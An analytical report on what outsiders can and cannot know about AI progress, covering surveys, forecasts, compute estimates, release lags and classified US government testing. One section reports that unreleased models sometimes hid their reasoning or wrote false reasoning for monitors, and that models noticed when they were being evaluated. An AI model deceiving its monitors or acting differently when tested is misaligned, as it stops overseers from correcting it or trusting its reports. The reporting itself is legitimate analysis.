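In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment to test what outsiders could work out for themselves. It asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb using only public information. The laboratory told them the likely results of any tests they proposed, which a real outsider would have had to find out another way. By 1967 two of them had finished a design, which the laboratory's experts judged credible.

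The physicists could do this because the laws of physics are the same for everyone. They couldn't have used physics to work out how many missiles the Soviet Union had built, since that depended on decisions in Moscow. Outsiders who study AI face both kinds of problem. They can learn much from published research about what should be possible, but they can't deduce what a company has already trained or how fast its work is going.

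### What AI company staff expect

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its own staff and US adults mostly the same questions about AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91 percent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by then, compared with only 5 percent of US workers. But the two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

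PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum, summarised the survey's methods. The 1,334 staff came from every department and answered an internal poll. The 10,980 adults belonged to an online panel that people choose to join, and the polling company weighted their answers to match the US population. The adults could answer "don't know", and between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those people out. Counting them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery would lower the 39 percent to between 31 and 34. The staff had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. When the pollsters asked a new sample of adults in September, the figure had risen from 39 to 44 percent.

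The 91 percent is a share of people, not a probability. If every employee put the chance at 60 percent, all of them might answer yes. The 1,334 answers are also not independent, because the staff use the same models, read the same internal messages and talk to one another.

Other well-informed people expect slower progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. Some of the industry leaders may be insiders, but most of the panel probably are not. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The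 median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates can't be compared directly with the Anthropic survey, because making one Nobel-level discovery is much less demanding than outperforming people in every office job.

The survey also coincided with a release lag. It included a question about METR's "time horizon", the length of software task that an AI model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the published record was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic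 had finished training before the end of March. Most of the progress that the panel expected over eight months had therefore happened before the survey opened.

### How earlier AI forecasts turned out

Forecasts whose outcomes are known offer a better test than surveys about 2030, though few compare insiders and outsiders directly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity, and many of its short-run questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts in the relevant subject. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Simple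 algorithms did as well as the individual forecasters. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress on three standard benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

These experts had training, but most had no access to unreleased models. The best record of forecasts by people who did have access is company leaders' public statements. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares various groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) assesses prominent public predictions.

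| Forecast | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open maths problem in about 2054 | median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined yearly revenue by the end of 2026 | superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI writes 90 percent of code by 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | missed |
| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | missed |
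| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, head of xAI | missed |

Outsiders expected slower progress than actually occurred, while insiders expected it to be faster. By September 2026 the Ledger had settled only five predictions, and four had failed, including one by Geoffrey Hinton, an academic pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete. But the Ledger covers what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be extreme. It also gives the same verdict to a prediction that comes true a few months late as to one that never comes true. Todd looked at the size of the errors and found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. In his view, anyone who assumed that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. By contrast, the researchers' median date for the maths problem was wrong by about 28 years.

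Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he had some interest in finding the optimists right, though he also lists his own misses. He gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a maths problem by the end of 2027.

The leaders' smaller errors don't prove that they benefited from secret information. They control some of the things they forecast. A chief executive who predicts that AI will win a gold medal in mathematics can assign a team to work towards it. Progress also sped up during the period, so anyone who habitually expects fast progress would have scored well, with or without access. Only a slowdown would show whether the leaders can predict one, and their three misses for 2025 are a small reason to doubt that they can.

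### Information, experience or enthusiasm?

Anthropic's staff were more optimistic than the public about how fast AI will improve, but for the most part they did not rate its present abilities higher. They should have done so if their optimism came from seeing much better unreleased models. The staff may have answered only about models on sale, or the survey's eight tasks, which ran from routine emails to Nobel-level discoveries, may have been too broad to show a lead of a few months. Still, secret knowledge of current models is unlikely to explain most of the 52-point gap between the two groups.

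Insiders may also have better evidence about how fast AI is progressing inside a company, which outsiders can't easily observe. In the autumn of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up. The estimate had a large effect on some outside forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human ones. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. All of them now thought it likely to happen during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Part of this shift may be an overreaction, since METR said it would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate.

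Daily experience probably matters too. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. They also followed the same employees over time and found that their output rose as they took up new AI tools. Someone who has seen that happen at work has a reason to expect more of it, even without access to secrets. But an AI company is an unusual workplace because so much of its work is programming, which AI does well, so a nurse and a software engineer could agree completely about AI and still give very different answers about their own jobs.

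People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used the AI tools of the time, yet believed they had been about 20 percent faster. When METR (2026) later surveyed people on how much AI had increased the value of their work, the typical estimate for March 2026 was a doubling. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they remembered such findings. They work closely with AI every day, so familiarity alone does not produce high estimates. Among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff and 26 percent of US adults told Sacher and colleagues that it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, though both figures may be too high.

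Self-selection could account for much of the gap. Anthropic's founders believed from the start that AI would become extremely powerful, and people who doubt this are less likely to apply for a job there. Suppose 80 percent of recruits already expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 when they joined. Then working at the company would account for only 11 points of the gap, and self-selection for the other 41. The published results don't separate new staff from longer-serving staff. Comparing people who joined with people who turned down an offer would be more informative than that breakdown.

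Money pushes in the same direction. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes a public company worth $1 trillion whose staff include both true believers and people who hoped to profit when it sold shares. Employees have little to gain from misleading an internal poll, but people can sincerely believe what would make them rich. Most superforecasters have no such stake. In the nine months to May 2026, they raised their forecast of AI's effect on society by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, about twice as much as the experts did. People with little to gain moved towards the insiders' view as evidence became public, so enthusiasm and money can't fully explain that view.

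Insiders' record on the speed of AI progress is also weak evidence of how well they judge harm, which they worry about less than the public does. Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, describes a "night and day" difference between a worried public and optimistic AI insiders. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 57.5 percent of experts and 69.8 percent of superforecasters expected AI to benefit the US over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. Selection and financial interest could produce this optimism as easily as they could produce a belief in rapid progress. Benchmarks have since shown that the public expected too little progress, but there is no comparable set of resolved forecasts for harm.

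## What do outsiders get wrong because AI companies keep things confidential?

Outsiders can seldom check their guesses about AI companies, but in December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote that public estimates of the computing behind its models had typically been too high. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations (basic arithmetic steps). These included some models that had advanced the frontier.

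### How outsiders estimate training compute

AI companies rarely publish how much computation they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it from other facts, such as cost. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If Anthropic spent $40 million renting Nvidia's H100 chips at $4 an hour, it got ten million hours. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but training achieves only part of that, perhaps 30 percent, so the total would be about 10^25 operations. If Anthropic instead spent $80 million at $2 an hour, achieved 40 percent, and used a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed, the total would be slightly over 10^26. Both sets of assumptions are plausible, but the estimates differ by a factor of ten.

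Other outsiders start from the price customers pay. A model with more parameters (the numbers it learns in training) costs more to run, so outsiders can use the price to guess its size. They then guess how many tokens, or fragments of text, it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so multiplying the two guesses by six gives an estimate of the total computation.

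Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the forum LessWrong, had estimated that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3×10^26 operations to train. After Kaplan's post, he explained where he had probably gone wrong in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had assumed that the chips serving Anthropic's customers ran at 60 to 70 percent of capacity. If the true figure is nearer 40 percent, each answer takes more chip time, and a model sold at the same price must be smaller. Nesov now guesses 450 billion parameters instead of 650 billion, and 60 tokens of training text per parameter instead of 120.

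The old figures give 3×10^26 operations and the new ones about 7×10^25. A larger model needs more operations per token and usually trains on more tokens, so cutting the parameters by less than a third halves the total. Halving the tokens per parameter halves it again.

Random mistakes should have made estimates too low about as often as too high. If Kaplan is right that they were usually too high, one likely reason is that estimators all expected each generation of models to use far more computing than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, would have needed 10^27 operations to continue the trend of earlier GPT models. But the research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less computing than its predecessor in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies had found cheaper ways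 to improve their models and kept most of the details secret.

Kaplan's correction is itself hard to check. It covers only most of the year's models, and Nesov thinks the largest, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 operations. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as acknowledging that the disclosure hurts Anthropic competitively. McCandlish also wants regulators to lower their usual threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, which he expects to affect Anthropic more than most developers. Accepting these disadvantages makes the company's claim more believable, though a reputation for training models cheaply also appeals to investors.

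### What the error does to forecasts

If outsiders overestimated every model's training compute fourfold, they would still measure the right growth rate, but they would misjudge how soon other groups could build a dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous model took 10^26 operations to train, outsiders think it took 4×10^26, and training methods become six times as efficient every year. A group limited to 10^25 operations would need a tenfold gain in efficiency to build the model, which would take about 15 months, but outsiders would think it needed a 40-fold gain, which would take about 25 months.

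The forum user backslashN raised a related worry about proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. If leading models need less computing than negotiators think, smaller clusters that nobody monitors could train them. Nesov replied that this depends on which capabilities are dangerous. He guessed that a model as strong as Anthropic's Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 operations to train, even with the latest methods.

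Some forecasts extrapolate compute directly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026, and over 200 by 2030. The count may prove roughly right, but anyone who used it to judge how many highly capable models exist would miss those below the threshold, including most of that year's Claude models.

Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability because companies now use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, to improve models after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports figures from Kaplan's post that show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. But on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4o scored 127 and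 o1 scored 142.5. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training behind o1 probably used less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. An outsider who looked only at total compute would have judged the two models about equally capable.

Outsiders can't learn much about any one model from spending figures either. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 percent efficiency, that would buy about 7×10^27 operations, enough for 70 training runs of 10^26 operations each. But most of the money could have gone on experiments or on serving customers.

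### What happens inside the companies

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Staff might use such a system to write code, run experiments or help train its successor. The paper quotes the first International AI Safety Report, from January 2025, which stated that "very little is publicly known about internal deployments". Outsiders usually don't know which safeguards the internal version of a model has, which employees can use it, or what it is allowed to do. Stix and colleagues thought that companies might use these systems with incomplete safeguards, but found no public evidence either way.

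In the second edition of that report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers, who may entrench useless rules if they act early and leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. Waiting is riskier when evidence arrives late, and the report shows how quickly published evidence can become outdated. In February 2026, it reported that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human about half an hour. By May, METR's figure for Mythos Preview was just over three hours at 80 percent reliability. Some of the difference reflects the time more than 100 experts need to write a report, and "reliably" may not mean 80 percent. Still, anyone who relied on the half-hour figure that spring probably underestimated the length of tasks AI agents could complete several times over.

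In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked researchers whether companies would keep their best systems to themselves (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

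Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25, so the sample was small and self-selected. The most common reason for expecting companies to keep models secret was that releasing them would help competitors. Many also pointed out that chips serving customers can't run experiments, and one researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Those who expected release mostly thought companies would need the revenue and have to keep impressing investors. So far both sides have been partly right, because the leading companies use stronger models than they sell but keep selling new ones.

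Outsiders know even less about how much these models speed up the companies' own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an outside researcher says he would radically shorten his AI timelines if he believed the claim. He guesses that some people at Anthropic would lengthen theirs if the gain turned out to be much smaller.

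Even a large gain in individual engineers' output might have only a modest effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI* points out that research depends on having enough computing for experiments as well as on engineering. An outsider would need to know how a company's projects use both before estimating a rate of progress from a fourfold gain in output. In September, Anthropic started to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much research AI performs, how well people oversee it, and how the company allocates its computing.

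### How long capabilities stay hidden

Kaplan's figures also let readers measure a release lag. Anthropic plotted three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, on the same capability index as its released models.

| 2026 | Anthropic's internal model | Best released Claude model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2 |
| September | 181.8 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4 |
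| November | 186.3 | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9 |

Over these three months, the released models improved by 4.8 points and the internal ones by 10.5. Because the lag was growing, outsiders saw less than half of the progress. The 6.9-point gap in November equaled about two months of progress at the internal models' pace, or three and a half months at the average pace of released models since June.

Three models are weak evidence of a trend, and Anthropic chose which ones to show. It may have left out a stronger model it had in August, in which case the gap grew less than the table suggests. The dates are also uncertain. 凤凰网 places Fable 5.2 in September, which would reduce that month's gap to 2.4 points, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports that the model took first place in a public ranking in the second week of November.

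Outsiders can judge unreleased models more easily in mathematics, because a mathematician can check a proof without access to the system that found it. In the spring of 2026, *AI #162* (thezvi) noted that an internal OpenAI model had solved three more of the problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. It added that Anthropic had so far stayed out of such displays and that its models tended to be relatively weak at mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that the proof came from an unreleased "research" version of Claude, and that an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other problems.

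An outsider who took Anthropic's silence in the spring as a sign of weakness would have been badly surprised, but it is unclear whether the company was hiding a model that was strong at mathematics then or built one later. A published proof shows what a model did on one occasion, but not when the model could first have done it or how many other problems it failed to solve.

The table gives rough lags for the cases with usable dates. It separates the wait for evidence of a capability from the wait for a model that outsiders could use.

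| Model | In the company by | Wait for public evidence | Wait for a comparable public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about September 2022 | about 6 months | about 6 months |
| Mythos Preview | March 2026 | about 1 month or less | about 3 months (Fable 5) |
| Anthropic's August model | August 2026 | about 4 months | about 1 month (Opus 5.5) |
| Anthropic's September model | September 2026 | about 3 months | over 2 months so far |
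| Anthropic's November model | November 2026 | a few weeks at most | none yet |
| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | November 2026 or earlier | unknown | none yet |

The GPT-4 date comes from OpenAI's statement, recounted by Field and colleagues, that it spent six months on safety work before release. Fable 5 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview because the two have the same pretraining loss, though they may differ in other ways. Most of these lags are minimums, since a company may have had an early version of a model before the first known date.

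A lag of one to three months now hides more progress than it once did, because AI is improving faster. Anthropic says the length of task that AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. At the new rate, a three-month lag hides a 1.7-fold difference in task length, almost as much as the 1.8-fold difference that a six-month lag hid at the old rate.

### Warnings that double as advertising

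In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to generate fake news, spam and abuse. Journalists soon described the model as too dangerous to release, and some AI researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating for publicity. OpenAI released progressively larger versions over the year. In August, two graduate students released their own copy of the full model, which they said anyone could have trained for about $50,000. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

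OpenAI had presented the delay partly as an experiment in how to release such models, so the outcome does not prove that waiting was wrong. But people who took the headlines literally overestimated the danger, and the episode gave sceptics a reason to doubt later warnings.

Mythos Preview attracted the same suspicion. Calling a product too powerful to sell draws more attention than selling it, and Anthropic offered its shares to the public later that year. Holding the model back may also have sacrificed fewer sales than it seemed to. If Anthropic was short of chips, it could not have served everyone anyway, and a safety warning would have made a better public explanation than a shortage.

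Outside evaluators could test Mythos's claimed skill directly, whereas with GPT-2 nobody had a good test for how much propaganda a text generator would cause. The 73 percent success rate came from the UK AI Security Institute, which has no financial stake in Anthropic. METR found that the model could complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure, though less reliably than three-hour tasks. Anthropic itself reports that Mythos found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, but dozens of partner organisations had access to the model and could have contradicted that number if most of the flaws were trivial.

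The warning about Mythos's capabilities was therefore largely accurate, even if Anthropic also meant it as publicity. The evidence about likely harm is weaker, because the Institute's targets were easier than real networks and Anthropic gave defenders a head start. In November, PYMNTS reported that OpenAI had restricted its own cybersecurity model to vetted users. This is some evidence that the concern is real, since a rival had no reason to help Anthropic's publicity, but OpenAI may have wanted similar publicity for itself.

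### What unnamed employees can establish

In late November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to control in some tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

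Two dozen people can show that a dispute exists, but not how widely their colleagues share their views. Even if 25 of them had worked at Anthropic, they would equal about 2 percent of the 1,334 employees who answered its August survey. A company that size would probably have 25 very worried employees whether or not most of the staff agreed with them. The sources may also have heard the same alarming results at the same meetings, in which case their accounts are not independent. People who risk their jobs to talk to a reporter also usually want to change something, as Wellerstein said of officials who leak nuclear secrets.

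Other evidence supports parts of the story. Neither company denied the dispute in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Ten days later, Kaplan confirmed that Anthropic was internally using a stronger model than any it sold. According to 凤凰网, he also acknowledged that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become somewhat harder to read, and that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked.

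Kaplan's post also contains contrary evidence. An automated audit scored four recent Claude models for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users (lower is better). The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67, so the more capable models behaved better. But the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which might have improved its score. All four models have been released, whereas the sources were worried about unreleased ones. Outsiders have good reason to believe that the unreleased models are more capable and that some of the people who work with them are frightened, but can't yet tell whether the fear is justified.

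### The case for keeping quiet

The companies' best argument for secrecy is that even a single number can help a rival. If a competitor learned that Anthropic had trained a leading model with a quarter of the computing power everyone had assumed, it would know that a more efficient method exists and could tell its best researchers to look for it. Governments learned from the bombing of Hiroshima, in much the same way, that an atomic bomb would work. Openness could therefore speed up the AI race even when the developer wants to slow it, and the competitor that benefits might be a hostile state or a company that cares little about safety.

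Releasing a model gives away more than publishing a number about it, because competitors can train their own models on its answers. Some of the researchers who spoke to Field and colleagues gave this technique, called distillation, as a reason to keep the best systems internal. Publishing a detailed test of a dangerous capability can also teach people how to use that capability.

Disclosing a measure can even make it less reliable. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. Kaplan answered that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that a developer could make its loss look worse to stay within the limit, at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. Researchers have no such reason to distort a number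 they use only among themselves.

Some companies go further and treat forced disclosure as a kind of theft. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Elon Musk's xAI challenged a law on training data, arguing that disclosure would effectively destroy the value of its methods, but a federal district court upheld the law's main requirements.

These arguments are much stronger for methods than for dates and overall test scores. A competitor can't build anything from knowing that Anthropic had a model in September that scored 181.8, although the news might encourage it to spend more. OpenAI published its loss curve on 22 November and Anthropic followed within two weeks, including figures for unreleased models. Both evidently thought any harm from disclosure would be tolerable, though each chose what to show and when.

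Most AI companies were disclosing less by 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scored 13 AI companies on how much they tell the public about their models and business practices. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in the previous edition, though part of the drop comes from changes to the criteria and the group of companies. The scores measure how much a company discloses, not whether its models are safe or its statements are true.

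AI companies withhold some of the information outsiders need to estimate training compute. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. The five companies that let anyone download their models scored better on average than the other eight, but three of the five, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, were still in the bottom half. Ten of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, disclosed nothing about their energy use, according to Stanford HAI. The power consumption of common AI chips is public, so an energy figure for a single training run would have let Nesov and other estimators check their estimates independently.

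## What happens when a government classifies its tests of AI?

A company can later publish test results it has kept confidential, but it usually can't publish results that a government has classified. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified test of AI models' hacking skills. He gave a central role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secret systems.

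### What the order keeps secret

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting other officials. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) points out that even a model's developers may not learn the benchmark if they lack security clearances.

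The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early. In the order's text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as coming just before public release instead.

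The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval. Breaking Defense (2026) nevertheless observed that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the agency can assess a model whether or not its developer joins the framework. But the NSA can hardly test an unreleased model without being given access to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

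The public therefore knows which agency leads the testing and that it concerns hacking, but not what tasks the models attempt, what score makes a model "covered", or how any model did. *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria are public. For example, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Outsiders will still sometimes misapply this rule by overestimating a model's training compute.

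### The unpublished framework

The order did not classify the voluntary framework, and many observers expected to read it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but declined to describe it. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the White House would not "broadcast" documents to everyone just because they were unclassified. The next day officials went over the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

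Some of the contents leaked at once. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either phrase. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it.

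Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions. If companies follow that advice, the review could miss a model that a company uses internally for months or never intends to sell.

On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework. According to Semafor, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had just asked for it in a letter. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act. The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost nothing in them except redactions and the names of two officials.

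On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes an index of 30 withheld records, totalling 60 pages. One is a seven-page file called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September.

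The government's reasons for withholding the framework are hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. One reason was Exemption 1 of the Act, which applies only to properly classified information. Yet Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) had argued that the framework appeared to be unclassified, since an official had said so and the White House had shown it to private companies. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or part of the document may have been classified from the start. Officials may also have classified it later, which the rules allow under some conditions even after someone has requested a document.

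### What the NSA reportedly does

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, Axios, 6 December 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and "occasionally slows" them. VandeHei wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. He approved of the cooperation between government and companies but could not explain why officials hid this part of it.

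The report does not name the models, give their number beyond "several", or say when or on what grounds the government acted. Outsiders may already have known about some of the cases. On 12 June the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order that led it to suspend Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. Officials used export-control powers that, according to Protect Democracy, nobody had previously used to control access to a model. They lifted the controls on 30 June. Also in June, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to limit its next models to approved partners. VandeHei's report reveals few new interventions if he was counting these models, but if he wasn't, the government has stopped or delayed models that the public has never heard of.

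The government has promised not to require approval, so it can't formally reject a model under the order. But after the events of June, a developer has good reason to treat a government request as an instruction. The June cases make the report plausible, though it still calls for some caution because both sides benefit from a story that makes the NSA look vigilant and the companies' models look powerful.

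### What a release or a delay tells outsiders

Suppose models' hacking skill is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the government delays every model above some threshold. If outsiders know the threshold is 70, they should estimate a model's skill as the average for its group, which is 35 for models released on time and 85 for delayed models.

Now suppose the threshold is secret, and outsiders think it is equally likely to be 50 or 90. When officials hold up a model, the lower threshold becomes more likely, because five times as many models score above 50 as above 90. Outsiders should then estimate the model's score at about 78.

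If the verdict is secret too, outsiders can see only that a model is late. Suppose 30 percent of the models that pass are late anyway, perhaps because the company is short of chips. The estimate for a late model then falls to about 62.

| What outsiders know | Estimate if the model is on time | Estimate if the model is held up or late |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the verdict | 35 | 85 |
| Only the verdict | 38 | 78 |
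| Neither | 38 | 62 |

In this example, outsiders learn less when the verdict is hidden than when the threshold is hidden. Even the last row is optimistic, because it assumes that outsiders know when the model was due. Companies rarely announce a release date for a model they haven't revealed, so outsiders may not notice a delay.

A real release is also less reassuring than the table suggests, because a company may release a model that has crossed the threshold. The NSA may have found the model harmless, or found it dangerous and accepted the company's safeguards, or the company may never have submitted it. A model with a low hacking score could still be good at something the benchmark doesn't measure, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

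The June cases show that outsiders can learn little from a reversal. Officials suspended Anthropic's models for 18 days and then allowed them back. In *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, Forlini (2026) says the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security in the meantime. That suggests the danger was real and the company reduced it, but officials might also have decided they had overreacted. Outsiders had more reason to worry about the original models if the first explanation is correct.

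The public can learn almost nothing from the government's silence if officials never comment on any model. A company can sometimes provide information, as Google did in July when it said it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Such a statement shows that officials could examine the model, but not that they were satisfied with it. Companies are also more likely to mention a review when it makes them look responsible.

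The review probably does more to obscure the danger of particular models than to distort the apparent speed of AI progress. If task length doubles every four months, a 30-day wait hides about 19 percent growth, and an equal wait for every model would not distort the trend. Outsiders' estimates would be less accurate if the NSA held back only the strongest models, because the public record would lack the most important results.

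### Why keep a test secret?

Hickok opposes much of the order but grants that a secret benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. If the NSA published its hacking tasks, it might also reveal weaknesses in real systems.

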